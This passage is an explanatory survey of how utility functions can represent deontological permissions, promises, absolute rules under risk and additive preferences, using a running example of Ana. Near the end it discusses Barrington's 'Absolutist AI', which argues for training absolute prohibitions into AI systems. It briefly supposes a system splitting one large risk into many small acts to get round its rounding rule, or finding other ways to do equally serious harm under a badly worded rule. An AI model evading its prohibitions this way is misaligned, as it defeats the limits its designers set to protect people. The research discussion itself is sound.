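| What Ana does with the tablets | Relief for others | Relief for everyone, with Ana's counted ten times |
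|---|---|---|
| Keeps both | 0 | 10 |
| Relieves two strangers | 2 | 2 |
| Relieves three strangers | 3 | 3 |

Relieving three strangers beats relieving two on both rankings, so Ana may not relieve only two. Keeping the tablets comes top on one ranking and relieving three on the other, so she may do either. Under the same theory, she may give her last aspirin to a stranger with a mild headache when her own headache is severe. The encyclopedia calls the theory simplistic, since the multiplier of ten looks arbitrary and the second ranking ad hoc, and mentions that Portmore and others have developed more sophisticated versions. Brown adds that theories of this kind violate Dominance. These theories reproduce the permissions by assigning two numbers to each outcome instead of one.

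The two rankings can also be combined into an incomplete one, in which relieving three ranks above relieving two and keeping the tablets is not ranked against either. Ana may then choose any option that no other option on the menu outranks. Brown's satisficing rule also fits this pattern if an option outranks only those worth less than 80 per cent as much.

Incomplete rankings are familiar in the theory of choice. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people may have to choose before they have finished judging, and that the theory should allow for this. Brown objects that more than one incomplete ranking can fit the same verdicts. If Ana may choose either of two options, she might consider them equally good or have no view on how they compare. We could try to find out which by asking her about a small improvement to one of them. If she considered them equally good,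 she should now prefer the improved option, but if she had no view, she may still have none.

These permissions are not preferences. Ana may think she is free to give the tablets away and still strongly prefer to keep them, and a single ranking can record that preference. We need the second ranking, or the gaps in the first, only if the record must also show what she thinks she is allowed to do.

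### The last apple

Under the satisficing rule, adding a better option makes a worse one unacceptable. Under some rules of politeness, an extra option instead makes another option acceptable. Amartya Sen gave the best-known example in his presidential address to the Econometric Society, published in 1993. A polite dinner guest takes nothing when only one apple is left in the basket, but would take an apple if there were two.

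Sen's guest violates Dominance, and even an incomplete ranking can't represent her choices. If taking nothing ranks above taking the apple when the basket holds one apple, it still does when the basket holds two.

An ordinary ranking can explain Sen's other, similar-looking example. Someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered cocaine as well. According to Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, her preferences need not have changed. She may rank tea without cocaine in the house first, staying at home second, and tea with cocaine in the house third. She learns from the offer which kind of tea she would be getting. This explanation doesn't work for the dinner guest, who learns nothing about the apple from seeing another one beside it.

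Sen suggested in 1997 that a person may first cut the menu down to the options that her own rules permit, and then choose one to which she prefers no other permitted option. Bossert and Suzumura built a similar theory of choice, in which a norm is a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. For the apples, the list needs only one pair, which consists of the menu with a single apple and that apple. The norm must permit at least one option on every menu. A preference relation fits a person's choices under the norm if, from every menu, she chooses exactly the permitted options that she likes at least as much as every other permitted option.

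We can test whether such a relation exists by examining the guest's choices. If she chooses X from a menu on which Y was admissible, she reveals that she ranks X at least as high as Y. If the norm had ruled Y out, we could not infer how she ranks X against Y. These comparisons can form chains, such as X over Y and Y over Z. Bossert and Suzumura prove that a complete and transitive preference relation fits the choices if and only if, whenever chains run from an admissible option to every admissible option on its menu, the person chooses that option, alone or with others.

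The dinner guest passes this test. When she leaves the last apple, her choice doesn't show how much she likes apples, so an ordering with the apple she takes from the fuller basket at the top fits both choices. Ana's promise to Ben can take the same form. If Ben holds her to it, the norm rules out Dev and the shift whenever she can help, and her preferences decide everything else.

The theory puts almost no limit on what the norm may contain, so we could explain any set of choices by listing everything the person didn't choose as forbidden and calling her indifferent between whatever remained. To avoid this, we need independent evidence of the norm, such as what the guest tells us about her manners.

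Even a norm that people follow is easy to formalize incorrectly. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner had earlier proposed a rule of never choosing the uniquely largest item. In their formal version, the guest avoids her favourite item if she has a single favourite. Bossert and Suzumura object that if the basket holds an apple and an orange, politeness doesn't require a guest who prefers apples to take the orange, because everyone else at the table may prefer oranges.

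### Putting the menu into the outcome

A defender of rankings can instead apply Dreier's recipe to the apples, as with promises, and describe taking the last apple as a different outcome from taking an apple and leaving another. The guest can then prefer taking an apple and leaving another to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the last apple. This ranking fits both of her choices. It also fits the broad sense of "outcome", since the history of an act includes what was in the basket.

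Similarly, if Ana buys Ben the birthday present worth 80 when the best one is worth 120 and costs no more, she gives him two-thirds of what she could have given. If the best one is worth 100, she gives him four-fifths. She may well care about the difference.

Unfortunately, the same method can make any choices fit a ranking. Suppose Ana would help Ben rather than work the shift, work the shift rather than see Dev, and see Dev rather than help Ben. These preferences are circular, so no utility function on the three options fits them. But we could treat helping Ben when she could have worked as a different outcome from helping Ben when she could have seen Dev. Doing the same for the shift and for Dev gives six outcomes. A utility function that assigns 1 to the three she chooses and 0 to the three she rejects fits all her choices.

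If the description of each outcome includes the whole menu, no outcome can appear on two menus. Dominance then can't fail, because it concerns the same two outcomes on different menus. Some ranking will fit the choices of anyone who is willing to choose something from every menu, so saying that her choices fit a ranking no longer rules anything out.

Brown also objects that if value depends on the menu, many different rankings fit the same verdicts, because nobody ever chooses between outcomes on different menus. His definition of consequentialism requires exactly one ranking. This objection matters less for a record of preferences, because the guest can tell us whether she would rather find one apple in the basket or two, even if she never gets to decide how many there are.

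In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed a limit on how finely we may divide outcomes. We should count two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple counts as a different outcome from taking one of several, since it leaves none for anyone else. Two outcomes that differ only in the colour of the basket would normally count as the same. Dividing outcomes within this limit can break up some circles of preference, but not all. If Ana helps Ben instead of seeing Dev, she disappoints Dev, but she doesn't if she helps Ben instead of working, which seems a good reason to separate the two outcomes.

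Broome's limit depends on a view about which preferences are rational, so it rules out nothing for someone who thinks any preference can be rational. Someone who only wants to describe Ana could instead ask the factual question of whether the difference matters to her in other situations. If she also leaves the last biscuit and the last chair, then she cares about whether she is taking the last one, and we can predict that she will leave the last slice of cake. A distinction that explains one choice and predicts no others only restates that choice.

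### Two promises for five o'clock

Suikkanen takes an example from Peter Vallentyne in which David has promised to call his wife at five o'clock and has also promised to call a friend at the same time. He can call his wife, call his friend or call neither. If a moral theory forbids all three options, he is in a prohibition dilemma. If it requires him to make both calls, although he can make only one, he is in an obligation dilemma. A theory with an absolute duty to keep every promise can easily produce both kinds of dilemma.

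Brown's theorem excludes prohibition dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, because a ranking always puts at least one option at the top of a finite menu. (On an infinite menu, even utilitarianism can produce such a dilemma. Portmore imagines that God will make total utility equal to any whole number you name, so you could always have done better by naming a larger one.) Dreier replies that a theory with prohibition dilemmas isn't plausible, so it doesn't matter if no ranking can match it. Martin Peterson would instead allow a cyclic ranking, in which every option is outranked by another. Such a ranking isn't transitive, so no utility function can represent it.

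Suikkanen examines several other ways to get dilemmas out of a ranking. One leaves the two calls unranked and forbids any option that doesn't rank at least as high as all the others. Brown thinks this misunderstands what it is to be best, since an option that nothing surpasses is surely one of the best. The approach also produces dilemmas where most people see none. If keeping promises and avoiding harm can't be ranked against each other, you face a dilemma even when meeting your friend at the café as promised would lead a demon to inflict 20 years of agony on her. Most people would say you should just stay away.

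The theory could also give David's wife and his friend a ranking each, and permit only an option that comes top of both. David's case then counts as a dilemma, but so does choosing between two brands of soap, since each manufacturer would be better off if you bought its brand.

Another approach adds an impossible act, calling both people at once, to David's options. This act outranks everything he can do, so whatever he does is wrong. To prevent dilemmas from appearing everywhere, we could include impossible acts only when it is the person's own fault that they are impossible. This restriction works for David, who forgot his first promise, but not for the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, who, through no fault of her own, has to choose which of her children will die.

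Portmore suggests a ranking that depends on what the person actually does. In an example from an early draft of Brown's paper, a couple want a child who, if born, would wish very strongly not to exist. Suppose only the preferences of actual people count. If the couple have the child, its wish counts, and it would have been better not to have it. If they don't, its wish doesn't count, and it would have been better to have it. David's ranking doesn't change in this way, because the same people exist with the same preferences whichever call he makes.

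Each method can be adjusted to yield dilemmas in the right cases, but Suikkanen finds little reason for the adjustments except that they produce those dilemmas. He thinks this gives us reason to doubt that moral dilemmas exist, but only if a theory and its translation are the same view in two notations and we have no independent grounds for thinking that cases like David's are dilemmas.

Ana's preferences don't depend on settling this. If she has promised the same Saturday to Ben and to Dev, she may believe that whatever she does is wrong and still prefer to keep her word to Dev. That option then ranks highest on her menu. For preferences, No Moral Dilemmas requires only that every menu contain an option she is willing to choose.

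A utility function can show that something has gone wrong, but not whether she thinks she has acted wrongly or has only had bad luck. If breaking her promise to Ben lowers her utility by 70, the function shows only that the best she can do that day is 70 lower than it would have been without the double booking. We could set a threshold and count any option below it as wrong, but Suikkanen has a case against this too. In it, someone has tricked you into pressing a button. If you let go, Timothy's arm will break, and if you don't, five billion people will die. Breaking someone's arm is normally wrong, so letting go should fall below the threshold, but most people think you should obviously let go. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because one option could always fall just below it while the alternative is vastly worse.

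## What happens to absolute rules when outcomes are uncertain?

So far, Ana has known what each of her options would lead to. Suppose now that she has an absolute rule against killing, which has lexical priority over everything else she cares about, including her promise to Ben. Ben lives across town, and if she drives there, she has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting and killing someone. She prefers helping Ben to staying at home, and staying at home to killing someone. She would rather drive if there were no chance of killing someone, but she would rather stay at home if there were any chance at all. Her preferences violate Continuity, because no gamble between helping Ben and killing someone is exactly as good to her as staying at home.

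Staying at home isn't perfectly safe either, since she might leave the gas on and kill the neighbours in an explosion. Lexical priority requires her to choose the option with the lower risk of killing someone. If that option is staying at home, with a risk of one in ten million, she stays there, however badly Ben needs her. Her promise counts only when two options carry exactly the same risk of killing someone, which almost never happens. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) quotes Shelly Kagan, who pictured people with such a rule huddled in a corner, afraid even to breathe too loudly.

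### No single number for each option

The problem also arises outside expected utility theory. Suppose we describe each option by two numbers and rank options by the first, using the second only to break ties. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that if both numbers can take any real value, no utility function represents this ordering.

To see why, suppose some function u did represent it. For every number x, the pair (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and at least one fraction lies between them. Choose one such fraction for each x. If y is greater than x, then (y, 0) ranks above (x, 1), so the fraction for y is greater than the fraction for x. Every real number would therefore have its own fraction. We can list all the fractions, so we could list all the real numbers too. But Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers, so u can't exist.

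This obstacle doesn't arise if there are finitely many possible outcomes and Ana knows which one each act will produce. A large enough penalty for killing is then sufficient, just as one for breaking a promise was when she could prevent only a limited number of later broken promises.

Uncertainty brings the obstacle back, even with only three outcomes: helping Ben, staying at home and killing someone. The first number is now the chance that Ana kills nobody, and the second is the chance that Ben gets his help. For any risk of killing someone between 0 and 1, Ana could face two gambles with that same risk. If she kills nobody, she helps Ben in the first gamble and stays at home in the second. She prefers the first, so each level of risk needs its own fraction, as each x did in the proof.

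If risks came only in whole billionths, a large finite penalty for killing would be enough. If helping Ben has a utility of 1, staying at home has 0, and killing someone has anything below minus one billion, then a one-billionth increase in the risk of killing someone would outweigh even the certainty of helping Ben. Smaller differences in risk require larger penalties, and no finite penalty works for all of them.

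The usual solution is to give each outcome a list of utilities, called a vector, instead of a single number. Killing someone could have the vector (−1, 0), staying at home (0, 0) and helping Ben (0, 1). To compare gambles, Ana averages each position separately and prefers the gamble with the higher first average, using the second only to break ties. If staying at home is completely safe, it scores (0, 0), while driving scores (−0.000001, 0.999999), so she stays at home. Melvin Hausner showed in *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954) that preferences have a representation of this kind if they satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, even if they violate Continuity.

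Vectors therefore represent absolute priority accurately, but they don't remove the problems it causes in practice. Some philosophers have used them to state the precautionary principle, which gives priority to avoiding catastrophe. H. Orri Stefánsson argues that any such model permits cycles of choice, leads to paralysis, or gives extreme importance to the smallest difference in value possible in the context.

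### Four ways to treat a small risk

Ana drives most days, and she believes that no benefit could justify killing someone. There are four common ways to try to represent both attitudes.

| How the representation treats killing | May Ana drive to Ben's? | May she kill someone for certain if the benefit is large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite disvalue | Yes, but so is everything else permitted | Yes, because all risky acts tie |
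| Large finite weight | Yes, if helping Ben matters enough | Yes |
| Probability threshold | Yes, if the risk is below the threshold and helping Ben matters enough | No |
| Rule about what she knows or intends | Yes | No, if she knows or intends that she will kill |

Assigning killing a utility of minus infinity fails because minus infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still minus infinity. Driving and staying at home both carry some risk of killing someone, so they have the same expected utility as deliberately running someone over. Martin Peterson's approach, which uses hyperreal numbers, would give these options different expected utilities, but it would rank them by the risk of killing first, so Ana would again have to stay at home.

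Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, recommends giving a rule a large finite weight. If Ana has a reason of weight W against an act that is certain to break a rule, she has a reason of weight p × W against an act that breaks it with probability p. If the rule against killing has a weight of 10 million, the drive's one-in-a-million risk of killing someone gives her a reason of weight 10 against going, and she goes if helping Ben is worth more than that. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms. But a benefit worth more than 10 million would justify an act that is certain to kill someone. Huemer accepts this, and doubts that any evidence favours an absolute rule over a very weighty one. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, looks for an alternative to weighting restrictions by the probability of violating them.

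One approach gives breaking the rule a finite weight and caps the total value of everything else. Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach defend it in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), using orthodox expected utility theory to answer critics of absolutism. In Barrington's illustration, killing someone has a value of −10 million, and all benefits together are worth at most 1,000. No benefit can then justify a risk of killing above 1 in 10,000, but large enough benefits can justify smaller risks. Ana may drive but may not kill, and an ordinary utility function represents her preferences.

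Barrington objects that a cap makes further benefits almost worthless once there are enough of them. Suppose saving a life is worth 1 million, a dollar is worth 1, and the value of saving lives is capped at 5 million. The president of a charity will save 5 million lives by going to work, and can save one more by taking a car that costs a dollar more to drive. The first life uses up 1 million of the cap, so the other 4,999,999 add less than 0.8 each on average. The additional life adds even less, so under the cap the president should keep the dollar.

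Ana could face a similar problem. If the world will contain benefits worth 995 whatever she does, the cap means that helping Ben can add at most 5. That isn't enough to justify a drive that makes her 10 worse off, even though Ben needs her help as much as before. A defender of the cap could count only the benefits that Ana's own choice affects, but would then need a way to decide what counts as a single choice.

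### Two risks that pass separately

Under a probability threshold, no benefit can justify an act whose risk exceeds a set level. In the simplest version, Ana treats any risk below the threshold as zero. Barrington points out that she would be indifferent between a car that kills once in a million trips and an otherwise identical car that kills once in ten billion. She would also treat a tiny risk of killing one person the same as an equally small risk of killing billions.

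The verdict can even depend on how the possible deaths are distributed. In another of Barrington's cases, two commanders want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4 per cent chance of malfunctioning, and both ignore possibilities with a probability below 0.3 per cent. If the first missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If the second does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people or one with 101. Each outcome for the second missile has a probability of only 0.2 per cent, so the second commander may ignore both and fire, while the first may not.

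Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem for probability thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to kill several people, and we can save them only by killing him. They assume that an absolutist would forbid this if he is innocent, meaning that he poses the threat by accident, but we can't be sure whether he is. Suppose a rule permits killing if the chance of killing an innocent person is no more than 5 per cent, and there are two such skiers, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The rule permits each killing considered separately but forbids killing both, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84 per cent.

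Huemer finds this strange because if each of two actions is right whether or not you do the other, it should be right to do both. A bomb disposal expert may be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. That doesn't violate the principle, because cutting either wire is right only if she leaves the other alone. The skiers' cases aren't connected in this way, since the skiers are on separate slopes and threaten different people.

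A utility function over all the combinations can't have this problem. Suppose killing both skiers is at least as good as killing only the second, and killing only the second is at least as good as killing neither. Then, by transitivity, killing both is at least as good as killing neither. The threshold has the problem because it applies to each act separately and also to the pair.

One reply is to apply the limit to whole sequences of acts, so that killing the first skier uses up most of the allowance. This seems sensible for two skiers, but less so for Ana's driving. If she makes 60,000 trips in her life, each with a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone, her chance of killing at least one person is about 5.8 per cent. A lifetime limit of 5 per cent would eventually require her to stop driving, although her last trips are no more dangerous than her first.

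Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.005 per cent, a thousandth of the 5 per cent limit. In a million such convictions, we would expect them to punish about 50 innocent people, so the limit forbids the whole policy. If jurors consider only the risks they have personally created, two jurors in the same trial may need different standards of proof because one of them has served before.

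We could instead limit the risk to each potential victim. This would allow Ana's 60,000 trips, since they put many different people at a tiny risk each. It would also allow the acts in the skiers case, because neither skier faces more than a 4 per cent risk of being killed while innocent. But two acts that endanger the same person can still each fall within the limit and together exceed it, and Huemer describes a worse problem. Suppose a soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it. Each city contains a million civilians. A limit of 10 per cent per person would forbid him to shoot the man but allow him to destroy the city, because each civilian faces only a 10 per cent risk.

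### What Ana knows and what she intends

Ana's rule might forbid only acts she knows will kill someone. If knowing requires certainty, the rule almost never applies, and a large enough benefit could justify an act with a 99 per cent chance of killing. If knowing requires less than certainty, we have to set another threshold.

Some philosophers hold that whatever a person knows has a probability of 1. If Ana knows that she won't kill anyone on the way to Ben's, then her risk of killing someone is zero, so she can drive with a clear conscience. Barrington replies that we can add a known risk to the example. Ana might know that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has swapped her car for a dangerous one, and she would still need to decide whether to drive.

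The rule might instead concern her intentions. According to an absolutist version of the doctrine of double effect, it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but it may be permissible to harm them as a side effect of pursuing something good. Ana doesn't intend to hit anybody, so she may drive. But this rule alone would also let her drive drunk, so she still needs another way to limit unintended risks.

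Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be absolutely certain of their own intentions, since some may be unconscious. Huemer thinks a defender could answer this by restricting the rule to conscious intentions. His main objection concerns people whose innocence is uncertain. A pilot who bombs a city to terrify the enemy might claim that he intended to kill its inhabitants, but not to kill *innocent* people, because his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. Most supporters of the doctrine would reject this excuse, since he had good reason to believe that his victims were innocent. They must then say how likely a target's innocence must be before the prohibition applies.

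### A decision theory for deontologists

In *Duty and Doubt*, Seth Lazar looks for a general deontological criterion of "subjective permissibility", meaning what a person may do given their imperfect information. If a firefighter burns off dry scrub to prevent a bushfire and the wind unexpectedly turns towards the town, starting the burn was objectively wrong, but it may still have been subjectively permissible if nothing that morning suggested the wind would change.

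Lazar thinks deontologists can use much of ordinary decision theory, because a utility can measure how strongly moral reasons of any kind support an outcome. The usual justifications for maximising expected utility suit them less well. One is that it gives better results in the long run, but deontologists deny that good results always justify the means. Another derives it from axioms like those in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and Lazar considers this approach hardly more promising. Graham Oddie and Peter Milne assume that an extra percentage point of probability matters equally whether it raises the chance of an outcome from 10 to 11 per cent or from 90 to 91. Someone who sets a 5 per cent limit on an outcome's probability rejects this, since going from 4.5 to 5.5 per cent matters far more to them than going from 1 to 2.

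The decision rule also has to change if people are permitted to do less than the best. According to *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options* (2017), permissions to favour or sacrifice our own interests require more than assigning new values to outcomes. Ana's permission to keep her painkillers is an example. For duties under risk, *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility* compares minimising expected wrongness with discounting each reason by its probability, and favours discounting.

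Lazar defends a single criterion against critics who may want separate principles for areas such as self-defence and rescue. He argues that we sometimes don't know which area we are in. If an act might either harm someone or benefit them, principles for harming and principles for helping could conflict, and we would need something more general to choose between them. Others would like philosophers to offer practical procedures instead. Lazar replies that good procedures also depend on practical experience, which philosophers don't necessarily have, though a clear criterion could still help the people who design them. He adds that AI already relies on decision theory, so without a deontological version, future AI agents will all be consequentialists.

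### Limits first, then the best of what is left

Barrington's own proposal, Filtered Maximization, combines a rule with a utility function. It gives outcomes a "duty value", which measures how badly they violate a person's duties. Ana first rules out every act whose expected duty value is too low. She then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value, counting both her duties and everything else.

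Suppose killing someone has a duty value of −10 million, breaking a promise has a duty value of −10,000, and the limit on an option's expected duty value is −1,000. Driving to Ben's has an expected duty value of −10, so it passes. Staying at home would certainly break Ana's promise, so it fails, and she has to drive. The limit allows a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 of killing one person, or 1 in 20,000 of killing two. If Ana has promised the day to both Ben and Dev, every option breaks a promise and therefore fails, and Barrington leaves open what she should do.

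Unlike a rule that treats small risks as zero, this procedure still ranks a safer car above an equally convenient but more dangerous one. We could give every gamble a single number by rescaling the expected values of forbidden acts to between 0 and 1 and those of permitted acts to between 1 and 2. But that number would not be an average of the outcomes' utilities, because filtering violates Independence.

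Suppose a rule forbids any option with more than a 5 per cent chance of killing someone, and two options share a 2 per cent chance of doing so. The first also has a 4 per cent chance of a terrible loss that isn't a killing, while the second has an additional 4 per cent chance of killing someone. The first option passes with a total risk of 2 per cent, and the second fails with 6 per cent. If we remove the shared possibility and scale up the remaining probabilities, the second option's risk is about 4.1 per cent. It now passes, and it is the better choice if the first option's loss is bad enough. Barrington finds this reasonable because the total risk determines whether an absolute rule applies.

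Filtering also violates Continuity, although Barrington claims otherwise. If an excellent option already carries the highest permitted chance of killing someone, then filtering rules out every gamble between that option and a killing, however small the added chance of the killing.

Other consequences are harder to accept. In one example, you point a revolver at someone, knowing that one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If it isn't, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. The 1 per cent risk is within the limit, so you should pull. Yet if you knew whether the loaded chamber was next, you should not pull, because you would either be certain to kill her or frighten her for nothing. Barrington replies that uncertainty removes the prohibition while leaving a reason to pull. Even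 so, you would have reason not to look inside the revolver, since whatever you found, you should not pull the trigger.

The procedure also lets people make a forbidden act permissible by leaving it to chance. If 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded, pulling the trigger is forbidden. But if you toss five coins and pull only if they all come up heads, the risk falls to about 3.1 per cent, which is within a 5 per cent limit. Barrington admits that this is difficult to justify.

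*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) uses a simpler version to argue for training absolute prohibitions into AI systems, because if a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, a mistake in its goals is far more likely than a good reason for doing so. The system rounds the expected weight of its duty violations to the nearest multiple of some number, so that small risks round to zero, and uses value to choose between acts that tie. A tiny difference in risk can still make the system treat two acts very differently if they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. To stop the system from splitting one large risk into many small acts, Barrington suggests making the rounding finer after it has taken some risks.

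Some critics expect advanced systems to abandon absolute rules, because violating the axioms of expected utility can lead to outcomes that are worse by a system's own standards. Barrington replies that an absolutist doesn't judge acts only by their outcomes, and that training can punish excessive risk even when the gamble pays off. For example, developers could penalise a system for prescribing a painkiller with a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient, even if it cures the headache. Such training would give the system no incentive to start maximising expected value, but the prohibition would still have to cover everything its designers want to prevent. A system with a badly worded rule against killing might look for other ways to do equally serious harm.

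## When can a utility function be a sum of separate terms?

Most of the penalties in Ana's utility function so far have simply added up. Two broken promises at 30 each lowered her utility by 60, whatever else was happening in her life. A utility function of this kind is additive. It has one term for each aspect of an outcome that she cares about, such as what she earns or whether she keeps a promise, and the utility of the outcome is the total:

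u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

A sum is attractive because it needs few numbers. In an exercise in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) describes ten aspects with ten levels each. These combine into 10 billion outcomes, but a sum needs only 100 numbers, one for each level of each aspect. He also warns that a sum may not exist in some of the cases where people would most like to use one. Whether it exists depends on the person's preferences and on whether the numbers must rank gambles as well as outcomes.

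### When a change of circumstances reverses a preference

Suppose Dev has moved to another city and Ana is deciding whether to follow him. Her employer may let her keep her job wherever she lives, or may close down.

| | Ana keeps her job | Ana loses her job |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to Dev's city | 10 | 0 |
| Stays where she is | 6 | 3 |

She wants to move if she can keep her job. If she can't, she would rather stay near her friends than arrive with no income. No sum fits these preferences. Both outcomes in the left-hand column include the same number for having the job, so her preference there requires moving to have a higher number than staying. The right-hand column requires the opposite, and both can't be true. This argument uses only the order of the outcomes, so changing the size of the numbers doesn't help.

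A sum therefore requires preferential independence. In *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, Keeney (1976) defines a group of aspects as preferentially independent of the rest if a person's ranking of outcomes that differ only in that group does not depend on the levels of the other aspects. In Fishburn's example of a failure, someone wants steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if tomorrow's is steak. In another, from Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, a commuter prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of petrol, but a bicycle to a car if she has none.

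For the same reason, we can't get Ana's original table for Saturday by adding a number for what she does to a number for whether Ben releases her. She prefers helping Ben to seeing Dev if Ben holds her to her promise, but prefers seeing Dev if Ben releases her.

### Why two aspects are harder than three

Preferential independence is not always enough. Suppose Ana cares about how many evenings a month she spends with Ben and how many weekends away she has with Dev, and always wants more of both. Bergstrom gives a utility function that would fit, x + y + xy², where x can stand for the evenings and y for the weekends. It makes her indifferent between the two combinations in each row of this table:

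| Combination | Same utility as | Utility of both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 evening, 1 weekend | 3 evenings, no weekends | 3 |
| 3 evenings, 2 weekends | 8 evenings, 1 weekend | 17 |

If a sum f(x) + g(y) represented her ranking, the rows would give us two equations:

f(1) + g(1) = f(3) + g(0)

f(3) + g(2) = f(8) + g(1)

Adding these equations and cancelling f(3) and g(1), which appear on both sides, leaves f(1) + g(2) = f(8) + g(0). Ana would then have to be indifferent between one evening with two weekends and eight evenings with no weekends. But these options have utilities of 7 and 8, so she prefers the eight evenings, and no sum can represent her ranking.

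The requirement she violates is called double cancellation. In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, Debreu (1959) studied when utility over independent aspects can be written as a sum. If there are two aspects that vary continuously and the ranking has no sudden jumps, a sum exists if and only if double cancellation holds throughout. If at least three aspects matter, double cancellation is no longer a separate requirement, and a sum exists if and only if every group of aspects is preferentially independent of the rest.

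A third aspect makes this difference because it can be used to measure the other two. Suppose Ana also cares about her pay, and her trade-offs between any two of the three aspects don't depend on the third. She would give up $200 a month to go from one evening with Ben to three. She is also indifferent between one evening plus one weekend and three evenings with no weekend, so the first weekend must also be worth $200 a month to her.

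If she starts with one evening and two weekends, she would be just as happy with three evenings, two weekends and $200 less. By the second row of the table, she would also be just as happy with eight evenings, one weekend and $200 less. Since the first weekend is worth $200, she would be just as happy with eight evenings, no weekends and her full pay. Double cancellation therefore holds. If she actually prefers the eight evenings, at least one of her trade-offs must depend on the third aspect. Fishburn's proof for three or more aspects uses compensating changes like these.

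Checking every group would be tedious, since ten aspects form 1,022 groups, leaving out the empty group and the full set. W. M. Gorman found a shortcut, which Keeney describes. If two overlapping groups are each independent of the rest, so are their union, the part they share and the parts they don't share. For ten aspects in a row, it is therefore enough to check the nine pairs of neighbours. However, *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples in which Gorman's theorem fails when independence holds only in a non-strict sense. Roughly, non-strict independence allows a preference to become indifference at some levels of the other aspects, as it would if Ana stopped caring about her pay whenever Dev was away.

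### Aspects that are either there or not

A promise is kept or broken, so Ana can't adjust how far she keeps it until it makes up for $200. The results above rely on such adjustments. For a finite set of outcomes, Fishburn gives exact conditions without them. Take two lists of outcomes in which every level of every aspect appears equally often:

- Ana moves and keeps her job; Ana stays and loses it.
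- Ana stays and keeps her job; Ana moves and loses it.

Each list contains one move, one stay, one job kept and one job lost, so any sum gives both lists the same total. But she prefers each outcome in the upper list to the one in the same position below, which would make the upper total higher. Fishburn proves that a sum exists if and only if no pair of lists, however long, produces such a contradiction. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes had already shown that checking lists up to some fixed length is not enough for every finite set. Fishburn suggests trying to construct a contradiction and treating failure as some support for a sum.

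Ana doesn't need to check all these lists if she can finely adjust some of the things she cares about. An aspect is "solvable" if adjusting it can make up for any change in the others. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* proves that two solvable aspects are enough for a sum to fit a person's full ranking, provided that a sum already fits her ranking of those two and her full ranking satisfies independence. Ana's utility function might therefore be a sum of terms for pay, free time and keeping a promise, even if only pay and free time are solvable.

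The theorem doesn't apply if no amount of pay or free time would make up for a broken promise, but a sum may still represent such preferences. Fishburn shows that a ranking with lexical priority always has an additive representation if there are finitely many outcomes. Giving one consideration priority over another doesn't mean that one changes what the other is worth.

### Adding up gambles

Suppose now that Ana cares about whether her relationships with Ben and Dev are going well. Her utility is 10 if both are going well, 4 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. These utilities come from her choices between gambles.

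An even chance that both relationships go well or neither does is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 to her. A coin toss that decides which one goes well, while the other goes badly, is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4. But an additive function must give the two arrangements the same expected utility, because each relationship has a 50 per cent chance of going well under both. If the function assigns b to Ben's relationship with her going well, d to Dev's going well, and 0 to either going badly, each arrangement has an expected utility of ½b + ½d.

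Fishburn's condition for a sum under risk, called additive independence, rules out Ana's preference. It requires a person to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever each level of each aspect is as likely in one as in the other, however the levels are combined. If someone ranks lotteries by expected utility, her utility function is a sum if and only if she satisfies this condition. When every combination of levels is possible, 50–50 lotteries are enough to test it.

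Fishburn's own example is income over two years. One gamble offers an even chance of $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both. The other guarantees $5,000 in one year and $100,000 in the other, with an even chance of either order. He suspects that many people would prefer the second gamble because it avoids two bad years. Under both gambles, each year has an even chance of either income, so an additive utility function gives them the same expected utility and can't represent this preference.

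If some combinations are impossible, the 50–50 test can miss a violation. Suppose one aspect has levels A, B and C, the other has levels 1, 2 and 3, and only A1, A2, B2, B3, C3 and C1 can occur. Swapping one aspect between any two of these outcomes either changes nothing or produces an impossible outcome, so we can't apply the test. But we could still offer a choice between two lotteries, one with a one-third chance each of A1, B2 and C3, and the other with a one-third chance each of A2, B3 and C1. Each level of each aspect is equally likely in both lotteries, so anyone who prefers one lottery to the other doesn't have an additive utility function.

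### How much is the interaction?

Ana's two relationships interact because the value of one going well depends on how the other is going. We can measure the interaction from the four outcomes:

u(both) − u(Ben only) − u(Dev only) + u(neither) = 10 − 4 − 4 + 0 = 2

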